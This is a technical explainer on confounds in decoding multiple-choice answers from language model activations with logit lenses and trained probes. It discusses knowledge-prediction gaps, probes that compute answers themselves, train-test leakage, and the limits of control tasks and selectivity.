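# Confounds in reading correct answers from a language model's activations with lenses and trained probes

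## What it means to read an answer from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because they can mark the answer from a single letter or number in the output. They can also predict the correct option directly from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing the question. These predictions are often right on questions that the model answers wrongly. Several research groups have concluded that in these cases the model had the correct answer but failed to give it.

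But a correct prediction from activations can have other causes. Identifying them requires knowing how a model gets from a question to an answer symbol and what kind of tool makes the prediction.

### From the prompt to the answer symbol

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2026) includes a sample question about which Python function converts a string to an integer. Four options follow, numbered (1) to (4), and then an answer prefix such as "The correct answer is (". The model has to supply the next symbol.

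The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In models of the size that Park and colleagues study, each vector holds roughly 4,000 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the case of Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about eight billion adjustable weights. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier token positions, and a feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing the inner parts of language models, write the update in essentially this form, leaving out the normalisation steps:

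$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{attention}_l + \text{feed-forward}_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector at layer $l$ for one token position. Researchers call $h_l$ an activation or hidden state, and they call the running vector across layers the residual stream.

Only one activation feeds directly into the answer: that of the last layer at the last token position. The model normalises it and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. In the notation of Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, slightly simplified, this is

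$$z = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L)$$

where LN is the normalisation, $W_U$ the unembedding and $h_L$ the last activation. The result $z$ contains one raw score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A further function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. To mark a multiple-choice question, researchers commonly compare the scores of the option symbols and count the highest as the model's answer.

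The model therefore has to choose an option and then produce the symbol in front of it. The second step is called symbol binding. Wiegreffe and colleagues isolated it with questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" Every model they tested always named the colour correctly when it could reply with the word, but some did poorly when they had to reply with a letter. A model that gives the wrong letter may therefore still have the right answer, at least on questions this easy.

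Choosing an option and matching it to its letter also happen at different places in the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of two models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, to predict which option wins. At the line break after the last option, the classifiers could predict the winner's place in the list from middle-layer activations. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in place, the same classifiers failed to predict the correct letter at the line break. The letter became predictable only in late layers, at the tokens just before the answer. Any report that an answer "is in the activations" therefore has to specify the layer, the token position, and whether "answer" means the content or the symbol.

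### Probes and lenses

Researchers use two main kinds of tool to turn an activation into an answer. A probe is a small classifier that they train on activations. For a question with $k$ options, a linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

where $W$ has one row of weights per option, $b$ is a vector of $k$ constants, and $p$ gives a probability for each option. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until $p$ fits a set of labels, and everything depends on which labels the researcher supplies. With the answer key as labels, the result is a knowledge probe, which predicts the correct option. With the model's own choices as labels, it is a prediction probe, which predicts what the model will say. The word "knowledge" in the first name describes the labels, and it should not settle in advance what the model knows.

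The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes the model's own last step and applies it to an earlier layer:

$$z_l = W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_l)$$

The logit lens produces a full set of logits from the activations $h_l$, as if the model had stopped at layer $l$. A variant, the tuned lens, first passes $h_l$ through a map that researchers train separately for each layer, without an answer key, so that the resulting logits match the model's final output. Knowledge probes have similar formulas, but unlike either lens, they include outside information about which answers are correct.

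An answer is decodable if a stated kind of reader can predict it from the activations better than chance on questions not used to train that reader. The kind of reader must be stated because different readers succeed on different questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied eight models of one to eight billion parameters on open-ended factual questions where the model did not rank the first token of the correct answer highest. They counted the correct answer as readable if it outscored up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace. Depending on the model, the correct answer was readable in 23.2 to 41.8 percent of these failures with the logit lens, 33.3 to 42.5 percent with a tuned reader, and 27.2 to 30.8 percent with a trained probe. A probe with random labels reached 10.0 to 14.9 percent. The three readers'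 rates are fairly close, but all three agreed on only 9.8 to 16.0 percent of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson therefore speak of decodability under a named reader and warn against treating it as a belief of the model.

### The knowledge-prediction gap

Park and colleagues provide the clearest case of a probe that outscores the model it reads. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on eleven sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they recorded activations at the final token of the answer prefix, just before the model produces its answer symbol. At each layer, they trained two probes of the same form on these activations: a knowledge probe, labeled with the correct answer, and a prediction probe, labeled with the model's choice. The labels therefore differ only on questions the model gets wrong.

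The researchers tried 32 prompt formats on validation data and kept the one under which the model spread its choices most evenly over the answer symbols. They presented each question in several option orders, so that every position was correct equally often and a probe could not gain accuracy by favouring one. They considered only layers where the prediction probe matched the model's choice more than 85 percent of the time, and chose those where the knowledge probe did best. They made this choice on validation data and measured accuracy on a separate test set.

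The table gives the accuracy of each model in percent, followed by the gain of the knowledge probe over the model in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Subject | Options | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common falsehoods | 4 | 58.8 | +21.3 | 56.7 | +19.6 |
| BBQ-Age | social bias | 3 | 83.2 | +9.3 | 59.9 | +29.3 |
| BBQ-Religion | social bias | 3 | 79.6 | +0.7 | 67.6 | +10.6 |
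| BBH-NLP | language and common sense | 4 | 61.1 | +5.1 | 59.6 | +3.9 |
| BBH-Algorithmic | logical puzzles | 4 | 51.0 | +4.4 | 45.1 | +5.5 |
| GSM8k | arithmetic word problems | 4 | 47.8 | +2.5 | 32.6 | +4.1 |
| MMLU Humanities | exam questions | 4 | 59.9 | +2.6 | 58.6 | +3.4 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | exam questions | 4 | 78.8 | +0.2 | 74.0 | −0.6 |
| MMLU STEM | exam questions | 4 | 65.2 | +0.2 | 54.7 | +0.2 |
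| ARC-Challenge | school science | 3 | 90.9 | +0.0 | 85.0 | +0.2 |
| PubMedQA | biomedical research | 3 | 72.3 | −0.3 | 75.7 | +0.0 |

The gains are about 20 points for both models on TruthfulQA and 29 points for Llama on BBQ-Age, but practically zero on ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM, which test factual and scientific knowledge. If models generally held correct answers that they failed to give, we might expect some gain on these ordinary exam questions too. Park and colleagues hypothesize that on TruthfulQA and BBQ the models override what they encode because they are biased toward definite answers over abstentions. They note that Llama picks "undetermined" on BBQ far less often than the probe does.

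The gap also appears in other models. On TruthfulQA, the knowledge probe beat Mistral 7B by 28.8 points and Qwen3 32B, a much larger model that scores 79.5 percent on its own, by 9.6 points. The result reversed on GSM8k, where the probe on Qwen3 14B reached 56.6 percent and the model reached 63.5 percent. Evidently, a linear probe at one layer can miss information that the model later uses.

A probe's gain in accuracy over the model is the share of items only the probe gets right minus the share only the model gets right. On TruthfulQA, the probe and Llama chose the same option on 62.1 percent of the test items. Given their accuracies, the probe alone must have been right on between 20 and 29 percent of the items, and Llama alone on between 0 and 9 percent.

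Park and colleagues also use the rate of agreement to measure the gap, and treat disagreement as a sign of knowledge that the model has not used. This works less well on hard benchmarks. Llama and its probe agree on only 53.7 percent of GSM8k items, which looks like a large gap. But the probe is wrong on more than 63 percent of the items, so its disagreement with the model is weak evidence of what the model knows.

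Park and colleagues conclude that many failures "stem not from missing knowledge, but from how the knowledge is utilized". Their slides for a talk at ICML, a machine-learning conference, say that "LLMs may know the answer, but fail to use it." As further support, they present a method that edits activations to make the model's choice match the knowledge probe's. Their conclusion relies on how they define knowledge. When the knowledge probe gives the correct option, they treat the model as having that knowledge in "linearly accessible" form, meaning that a weighted sum can extract it. Under this definition, any probe that outscores the model shows that the model has unused knowledge. Someone who doubts that the probe's success should be credited to the model will dispute the definition, even if they accept every number in the table.

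### A similar result with a different interpretation

Chételat, Cotnareanu and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar gain in *InnerThoughts* but interpreted it differently. They wanted a practical way to raise a model's accuracy with little computation. Working with Llama3 70B, they trained a small neural network to predict the correct option from the activations of all 80 layers at the last token position. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options, accuracy rose from 36.5 percent for the model alone to 47.2 percent with the added network. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best continuation of a passage, it rose from 82.2 to 87.2 percent. The increase on MMLU, from 73.9 to 74.1 percent, was not statistically significant.

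They suggest that the added network produces the large gains because it "perhaps helps precisely by learning the skills necessary to solve these problems". If so, the correct answers come partly from the network and its 68,226 training questions on AQuA. One of their comparisons fits this account. When they trained the language model itself on the same data (fine-tuning), it reached 48.5 percent on AQuA, hardly more than the added network achieved. Their network is nonlinear and reads every layer, so it has more capacity to learn a task than the linear probes of Park and colleagues. But with four options and some 4,000 numbers per activation, each linear probe still has about 16,000 weights, while the TruthfulQA training set has 2,208 items.

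### Three claims about having the answer

The statement that a model "has" the correct answer can mean at least three things:

- A reader can decode the answer from the model's activations.
- The model computed the answer, in the sense that its own processing singled out the correct option as correct.
- The model could have output the answer.

Accuracy on unseen questions measures how well a lens or probe can decode the answer from the model's activations. The table above reports only this accuracy. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model computed the answer, and to show that it could have output it.

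A probe can decode the correct answer from a model's activations even if the model never computed it. An activation holds a lot of information about the question and the options, and the probe, a weighted sum fitted to the answer key, may combine that information in a way that no later layer does. Wong and colleagues note that, in general, decoding a variable does not show that the model uses it. In their experiments, a probe could decode the winning option right after the last option, but editing the activations there along the probe's directions hardly affected the model's answer.

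Whether the model could have output the answer depends on the conditions one allows, and under a different prompt it often can. Park and colleagues report that Qwen 2.5 7B solves 91.6 percent of GSM8k problems when it writes a free answer, but 47.8 percent when it has to choose an option symbol directly. The knowledge probe reaches only 50.3 percent. For many of these problems, the model can therefore produce the correct answer although the probe cannot decode it at the moment of choice, presumably because writing out an answer gives the model more steps in which to work it out. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the probe reaches 80.1 percent, the model's choice among options 58.8 percent, and its free answers 41.7 percent. A free answer is harder than a choice among four, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the model would have given the probe's answers in a different format.

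A model that starts an answer correctly may still get the rest wrong. Ruscio and Thompson raised the score of the correct first token so that most failed answers began correctly, but most of the full answers were still wrong.

Several rival explanations can account for a correct reading without a correct answer that the model had and failed to give:

- The probe works out the answer itself, using information that the model never combined into an answer.
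- Correct options differ from wrong ones in surface cues such as length or negation, and the probe relies on these.
- The answer key has regularities, for instance a type of answer that is correct more often than the model selects it, and training on the key passes them on to the probe.
- A lens applies the last layer's unembedding to early layers that do not fit it, and the resulting scores are distorted.
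- The correct answer already stands high in the model's own output logits, and the reader merely applies a better rule for choosing among them.

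## Probes that work out the answer themselves

Researchers usually try to prevent a probe from solving the question itself by keeping the probe simple. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for instance, uses linear probes on the grounds that they are "simple enough to read what a state encodes rather than learn the task themselves". Whether a linear probe is simple enough depends on how much of the task a weighted sum of activations can compute.

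### What the question already determines

Information theory measures how much one variable reveals about another by their mutual information. For an answer $A$ and a question $Q$, it is

$$I(A;Q) = H(A) - H(A \mid Q)$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before seeing the question and $H(A \mid Q)$ the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With four equally likely options, $H(A)$ is 2 bits. A model computes its activations $f(Q)$ from the question by a fixed procedure, so the data-processing inequality applies:

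$$I(A;f(Q)) \le I(A;Q)$$

Processing a question can lose information about its answer but cannot add any. This is true even though a model's weights contain facts that the question does not mention, because mutual information measures what someone could learn if they already knew exactly how questions and answers are related. For such a reader, the text of a geography question settles the answer, so the model's knowledge of geography adds nothing.

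*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to BERT, an early language model. It added the mild assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations. An unlimited reader could then reconstruct the sentence from the activations, so the model loses no information either, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. Likewise, once attention has brought the text of a multiple-choice question into the activation, the activation contains as much information about the correct answer as the question does, whether or not the model answers correctly. The argument also applies to a model with random weights, as long as different questions give different activations.

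Pimentel and colleagues concluded that there is "no difference" between a probe that learns a task and one that finds the relevant structure in the activations, and they recommended using the most accurate probe available. Their own probes fell short of a perfect one, which could never extract less information from BERT than from fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. When predicting parts of speech in eleven languages, the probes extracted more information from BERT in only five. Pimentel and colleagues attributed the shortfall to limited training data and suggested that future work measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

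### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offered such a measure. It starts from a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may choose from, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best predictor in the set:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid X) = \inf_{g \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log g[X](A)\right]$$

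Here $g[X](A)$ is the probability that predictor $g$ gives the correct answer after seeing $X$. The usable information is the improvement over the best prediction without $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, processing the data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the plain text, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use almost none of that information until someone else does. A language model may likewise turn a question into activations from which a linear probe can predict the answer, even though the same probe could do little with the raw text.

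A rise in usable information from layer to layer is therefore a fact about the model. But it doesn't show how much of the computation the model did and how much the probe did, because the best predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ may complete a computation that the model only prepared.

Xu and colleagues' definition also assumes the reader already has the best predictor in the set, but a real probe has to learn a good one from examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, instead measure how much a reader with given starting assumptions can predict after $N$ examples. They found that with very little data, a reader can overfit to BERT's large vectors and predict worse than if it ignored them. A probe that fails after a few hundred examples may still succeed after many thousands. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020)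 presents a related measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard the task is to learn.

### How a linear probe can add two numbers

Suppose one weighted sum of an activation gives a number $a$ and another gives a number $b$. The model has not added them. A linear probe has to name the hundreds digit of $a+b$, where the total is below 1,000. Let

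$$s = \frac{a+b}{100} - 0.5$$

and give each digit $i$ the score $i s - i^2/2$. This score equals $s^2/2 - (s-i)^2/2$. Since $s^2/2$ is the same for every digit, the digit closest to $s$ wins.

For 327 + 471, $s$ is 7.48. Digit 7 scores 27.86 and digit 8 scores 27.84, while 6 and 9 both score below 27. The probe correctly answers 7. Written out in terms of the two numbers, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{i}{100}\,a + \frac{i}{100}\,b - \frac{i(i+1)}{2}$$

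This is a weighted sum plus a constant, which is all a linear probe computes for each class. Totals that are multiples of 100 produce a tie, but subtracting 0.495 instead of 0.5 breaks it correctly. The model did not have to compute or store the total 798 anywhere. The probe does the addition with its own weights, which it can learn by training on the answer key.

Digit 7 has only a small lead here because 798 is close to 800, so an error of more than two in reading $a+b$ could change the result. Most totals are further from a multiple of 100. If the probe reads every total as ten too high, it gets the hundreds digit wrong only for totals ending in 90 to 99, about a tenth of them.

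A linear probe can predict each digit only over one unbroken range of totals. It can therefore work out the hundreds digit but not the tens digit, since a 3 in the tens place occurs from 230 to 239, again from 330 to 339, and so on. A linear probe can still add up evidence and compare the results, which may be enough for some multiple-choice questions. For example, a model could represent how familiar an option is and how well it fits the question without ever combining the two, and a probe could learn the combination that best predicts the answer key.

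A linear readout can find a count that the model apparently does not use. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a linear readout recovered a running count from the last prompt token of six models, at every depth the researchers tested. When they changed the activation along the readout's direction, the models' answers stayed the same almost everywhere.

### Arithmetic errors in Gemma 2 2B

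In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested directly whether probes do the arithmetic themselves. They gave sums of two three-digit numbers, with totals below 1,000, to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers. They recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer.

The model got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, nearly always with an error in the hundreds digit. The researchers therefore put together 800 sums, half with the right hundreds digit and half with a wrong one, and with about the same number of sums for each digit the model produced. They trained on 560 of these sums and tested on the other 240.

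At every layer they trained several kinds of probe to predict the hundreds digit:

- A logistic probe, which is a linear probe with one row of weights per digit.
- A circular probe, which projects the activation onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle.
- An MLP probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.
- A regression probe, which computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the nearest whole number.

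All but the regression probe reached about 92 percent accuracy in the last four or five layers when trained on the model's own answers. The same three probes also exceeded 90 percent in late layers when trained on the correct answers. Sun and colleagues do not report accuracy on the model's errors alone. But if half the test sums are errors, a probe with 90 percent accuracy overall must be right on at least 80 percent of them, so it usually gives the correct digit when the model does not. Sun and colleagues found similar results in Phi-3, a Microsoft model.

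To test whether the probes were doing the addition themselves, Sun and colleagues trained MLP probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two original numbers. These probes were 88 to 100 percent accurate, depending on the digit. Yet probes could not predict the hundreds digit of the total with high accuracy until much later layers. The researchers reasoned that a probe able to add should succeed as soon as both numbers are available, so they concluded that the probes were not simply doing the arithmetic. But they did not claim that the activations hold a clean correct answer. They considered it more plausible that probes "refine partial, noisy information about the result".

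The regression probe's failure partly supports them. If both numbers were precise weighted sums of the activations, $s$ from the worked example would be one too, and rounding it would give the correct digit. The regression probe would then succeed, but it failed at every layer. Either Gemma does not encode the numbers this way, or 560 examples were too few to find the weighted sums.

But the comparison between layers is a weak test of whether the probes can add. Learning to recognise a digit takes less data than learning to add two numbers, and 560 sums may be enough only for recognising digits. The model can process over 300,000 different sums of this kind, so the researchers could have trained the layer-5 probe on far more of them.

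The probe also has to predict only one digit of the total. With randomly drawn digits, a probe that uses the hundreds and tens digits of both numbers and ignores the ones digits gets the leading digit right about 95 percent of the time. Sun and colleagues' set contains many more sums that Gemma gets wrong than a random draw would, and the shortcut might work less well on those. Even so, a probe can score above 90 percent without access to the full total.

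The most serious difficulty is that accuracy on the total could rise between layer 5 and the late layers even if the probe does the addition. Separate nonlinear probes can read each digit at layer 5, but a single probe might not easily use all the digits together. The model might then rearrange them into a form that makes addition easier for the probe. Training probes for the original numbers in late layers as well would help to test this, but Sun and colleagues report them only for layer 5. They do cite earlier work that places arithmetic in the late feed-forward layers, so the model's own partial result probably contributes to the rise.

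Sun and colleagues trained probes on plain sums of numbers with three to five digits, then applied them to word problems that the model solved in free-form steps. The best MLP probe predicted the model's digit 85 percent of the time and the correct digit 69 percent of the time. Reading the correct digit therefore depended more on the training setting than reading the model's digit did. This could mean that the probe supplied part of the calculation, or that the model's trace of the correct result was weaker. Sun and colleagues also asked the model to redo 178 steps that an error-detecting probe had correctly flagged as wrong, and the model corrected at most 11.8 percent of them.

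Giving the same probe a different input can help separate the model's contribution from the probe's. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of other models. If another model's activations work equally well, the prediction does not depend on anything special to the model under study. Text-only baselines test what the probe can predict from the wording alone, and control tasks test what it can learn from arbitrary labels. But if both models have worked out the answer, their activations may be equally useful, and swapping models will then make a real computation look like a property of the question.

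### Copies of the correct answer in the prompt

Sometimes the probe does not have to calculate anything, because the correct answer is already in the prompt. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that assign one word to KEY1 and another to KEY2, with filler text after each assignment. The model must then give the value of KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word twelve times to make this difficult.

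With 256 filler tokens after each assignment, Qwen2.5-3B answered only 20 percent of 800 prompts correctly. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on half of the trials to predict the correct word from the activation just before the answer. On the test trials where the model had chosen a wrong candidate word, the probe was right 73.9 percent of the time at the final layer and 8.3 percent at a middle layer. With 512 filler tokens, the final-layer figure dropped to 39.0 percent. The researchers concluded that the model had encoded the correct value but failed to use it.

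The chance level used for comparison is about 2 percent, since the list of possible answers has around 50 words. But the prompt assigns only two of those words. A probe that detected traces of both and picked one at random would be right about half the time, without any information about which word belongs to which key. The 39.0 percent at the longer distance is below 50 percent. The 73.9 percent is well above it, so the probe must be using something that distinguishes the two words. This could be the link between KEY1 and its value, or it could be that the correct word comes first and appears far less often than the other word.

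Karim and colleagues also argue that if a probe's predictions contain more information about the correct value than the model's output, the model fails to use available information. The mathematics is sound, but "available" information includes any leftover copy of the prompt. Their experiments with transplanted activations provide stronger evidence. Late attention layers tended to restore the correct value and late feed-forward layers tended to suppress it, which suggests that the model does retrieve the value, at least in part.

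The prompt for a multiple-choice question always contains the text of the correct option, so a trace of that text in the activations is unsurprising. The probe has to distinguish the correct option from the others, which are also in the prompt.

### Questions shared between training and test data

A probe can also learn answers from its own training data and repeat them when the same questions occur in the test data. This can easily happen when researchers show each question in several option orders and then split the resulting prompts at random. Unless the probe scores each option separately, it must still find where the learned answer appears in the new order, which makes the task somewhat harder.

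Sharing subjects between the training and test questions can be enough to inflate a probe's results. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained a small neural-network probe on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. With a random split, the probe's AUC was 0.904. AUC is the chance that a random correct case scores higher than a random incorrect one, and 0.5 is guessing. The AUC fell to 0.765 when all questions about the same scientist were kept together in either the training set or the test set. A different detection method on the same data fell only from 0.917 to 0.908, so some methods benefit from the overlap much more than others.

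*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a probe that predicted which of two replies people preferred. The dataset contained every pair twice, once with all the signs reversed, so the test set included mirror images of training examples. The probe scored 84.5 percent. Keeping both versions of each pair together, in either the training set or the test set, reduced the score to between 56.5 and 61.5 percent, depending on the settings.

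Overlap between the training and test sets can also push a probe's accuracy below chance. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often put one example of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe scored 24.4 percent. When the split kept each pair together, it scored 56 percent. A probe that had learned nothing would have been right about half the time, so this one must have matched test examples to their partners in the training set and given them the partners' labels.

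Not every probe benefits from overlap. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which studies error detection in reasoning, grouping all variants of a problem together changed the AUC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. But researchers can only find out whether a probe benefits by making this comparison. Dividing the data by question before creating any variants prevents the overlap. The code for *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also checks that no question appears on both sides of the split.

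Differently worded questions may ask about the same fact, so *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of hidden factual knowledge, filtered its training questions so that no facts overlapped with the test set. The study also found that a probe trained on 1,000 questions performed almost as well as one trained on 2,000. The filtering prevents the probe from reusing facts about particular items, but a general procedure it learned, such as the addition rule, would still work on new questions.

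## Control tasks and selectivity

Keeping training and test questions apart stops a probe from repeating answers it has already seen, but it does not measure how much the probe can learn without relying on information encoded by the model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed measuring this by training the same probe on random labels, which the activations would not be expected to encode. Many studies of question answering now cite this method, but Hewitt and Liang designed it for words, and it is much less informative for questions.

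### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. They took activations from ELMo, an early language model with two layers that bring in context, and trained on about 40,000 sentences with 45 possible tags. Their control task works as follows:

1. Draw a random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
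2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the context. If "dog" happens to draw the adverb tag, it is an adverb in every sentence.
3. Train a new probe of the same form on the same activations, with the random tags as labels.
4. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

The random tags follow no grammatical pattern, so the probe can predict them only by identifying each word and using the tag it learned for that word in training. The highest possible control score is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the training sentences, plus any correct guesses on the rest.

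| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large network do equally well on the real tags. But the network can also learn an arbitrary tag for most words, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the network's hidden layer to ten units lowers its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. Dropout, a common way to restrain a probe by randomly switching off some of its inputs during training, did not reliably improve selectivity.

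Selectivity also changed how Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggest that words are easier to recognise in the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore have little to do with grammar.

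In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023), Starace, Papakostas and colleagues repeated the test on RoBERTa, a later model. Their probes scored 96 percent on real tags and 63 percent on random ones. They trained for the same number of steps on both. Arbitrary labels probably take longer to learn, so more training might have raised the control score and lowered the selectivity.

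A selective probe is bad at memorising labels for words, but it may still combine features well, as in the addition example, which needs only a few suitable weights. Hewitt and Liang found a likely case of this in the errors of their large network. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the correct tag was singular. They suspect that the network detected the plural ending and the proper name separately and combined them. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

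### Random letters for questions

The method depends on words that recur. Because "dog" occurs in both training and test sentences, a probe that has memorised its random tag can use it again. Questions in a well-built test set don't recur. If every question gets a random letter from A to D and the test questions are new, nothing the probe learned in training can help it. Whichever letter $k$ it predicts, it is right a quarter of the time on average:

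$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_{k} P(\text{probe predicts } k) \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Selectivity is then just accuracy minus 25 points, and it ranks any two probes exactly as their accuracy does.

The linear probes that Park and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA have more weights per option than training items. A linear probe of this kind can normally fit any labels, including random ones. If the correct answers were replaced with random letters, it could score 100 percent on its training questions but would still score about 25 percent on new ones. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, that much memorising would have produced a high control score.

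*Knowing Before Answering* (2026), a study of models that answer from retrieved documents, shows the same pattern. It trained probes on a three-class task and then shuffled the labels. Across 13 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, probe accuracy was 69 to 91 percent on the real labels and 32.6 to 34.1 percent on the shuffled ones. The paper presents the large drop as a sign that the probe depends on meaningful labels rather than simply separating arbitrary classes. But a probe with a very large capacity for separating arbitrary classes would also have scored about a third on shuffled labels.

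Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, drew a stronger conclusion from a control of this kind. They trained a probe to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to four-option exam questions, using activations recorded while the model was still writing out its reasoning. This attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, averaged 88.0 percent accuracy over the course of the reasoning. With random labels it scored 28.2 percent. They inferred that the probe was "reading out information rather than performing separate extra computation". But a probe that solved every question by itself would also have failed on random labels, because no amount of computation can predict them.

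Part of the trouble may be that descriptions of the method have become looser. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", and adds that high selectivity indicates a representation that "genuinely encodes the target property". The first description leaves out the condition that the labels belong to words that recur.

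Shuffled labels have more modest uses. Repeating the shuffle many times shows how far a score can stray from chance on a small test set. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffling in roughly this way, to check whether labels and activations are associated at all, and separately compares the probe with one that sees only the text. Assigning each question a fixed random letter can also expose overlap between training and test data, because the control score will rise above chance if several versions of a question share a letter and appear in both sets.

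### The control on V*Bench

Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, used random letters to support a claim about where a model holds the correct answer. They studied five versions of a vision-language model that produces extra internal vectors between viewing a picture and answering a question about it. Their main test, V*Bench, has 191 questions about details in cluttered scenes. They trained linear probes to predict the letter of the correct answer. Depending on the version, the probes were 48.7 to 69.1 percent accurate at the activation that produces the model's answer, and 32.5 to 41.9 percent accurate at the last of the extra vectors.

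For the control, they gave each question a uniformly random letter and repeated the training with five-fold cross-validation, which tests each fifth of the questions with a probe trained on the rest. For all five versions, they report selectivity above 25 points at the answer position and below 10 points at the extra vector. They conclude that the probe's capacity alone cannot explain its accuracy at the answer position.

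The expected control score is 25 percent in both places, so the difference in selectivity between them equals the difference in accuracy, apart from noise. The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. At the extra vector, the most accurate probe scored 41.9 percent, which is 16.9 points above chance. For its selectivity to be below 10, the control probe must have scored at least about 32 percent. With 191 questions, chance typically moves a score by about three points, so a control score that high is possible but unlikely. Zhang and colleagues do not report the control scores.

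25 percent is the wrong baseline for this answer key. A is correct on 71 of the 191 questions and D on only 23, so always answering A scores 37.2 percent. Four of the five probes at the extra vector score lower than this. At the answer position, the weakest probe beats 37.2 percent by 11.5 points, less than half its lead over 25 percent. Hewitt and Liang avoided this problem by drawing random tags at the same frequencies as the real tags. Doing the same here would make the baseline fairer but would not test how well the probe can memorize, since the test questions would still be new to it.

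In a more useful comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the average activation over the question's tokens, before the model had produced any extra vectors. These probes scored between 43.9 and 62.2 percent, so much of what the probe could predict at the answer position was already predictable from the question's activations.

### Labels that recur across questions

A control task for questions can work if it assigns labels to something that occurs in both the training and the test data, such as the subject, the prompt template, the text of an option or the position of a token. The exam questions that Boppana and colleagues used cover 57 subjects. A researcher could draw a random letter for each subject and label every question in that subject with it. A probe that can distinguish the subjects and memorize their letters would then score close to 100 percent on new questions.

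When the same options appear in many questions, a researcher could instead assign each option text a fixed random number and treat the option with the highest number in each question as correct. A probe would have to recognise the option texts and remember their ranking to learn this artificial answer key.

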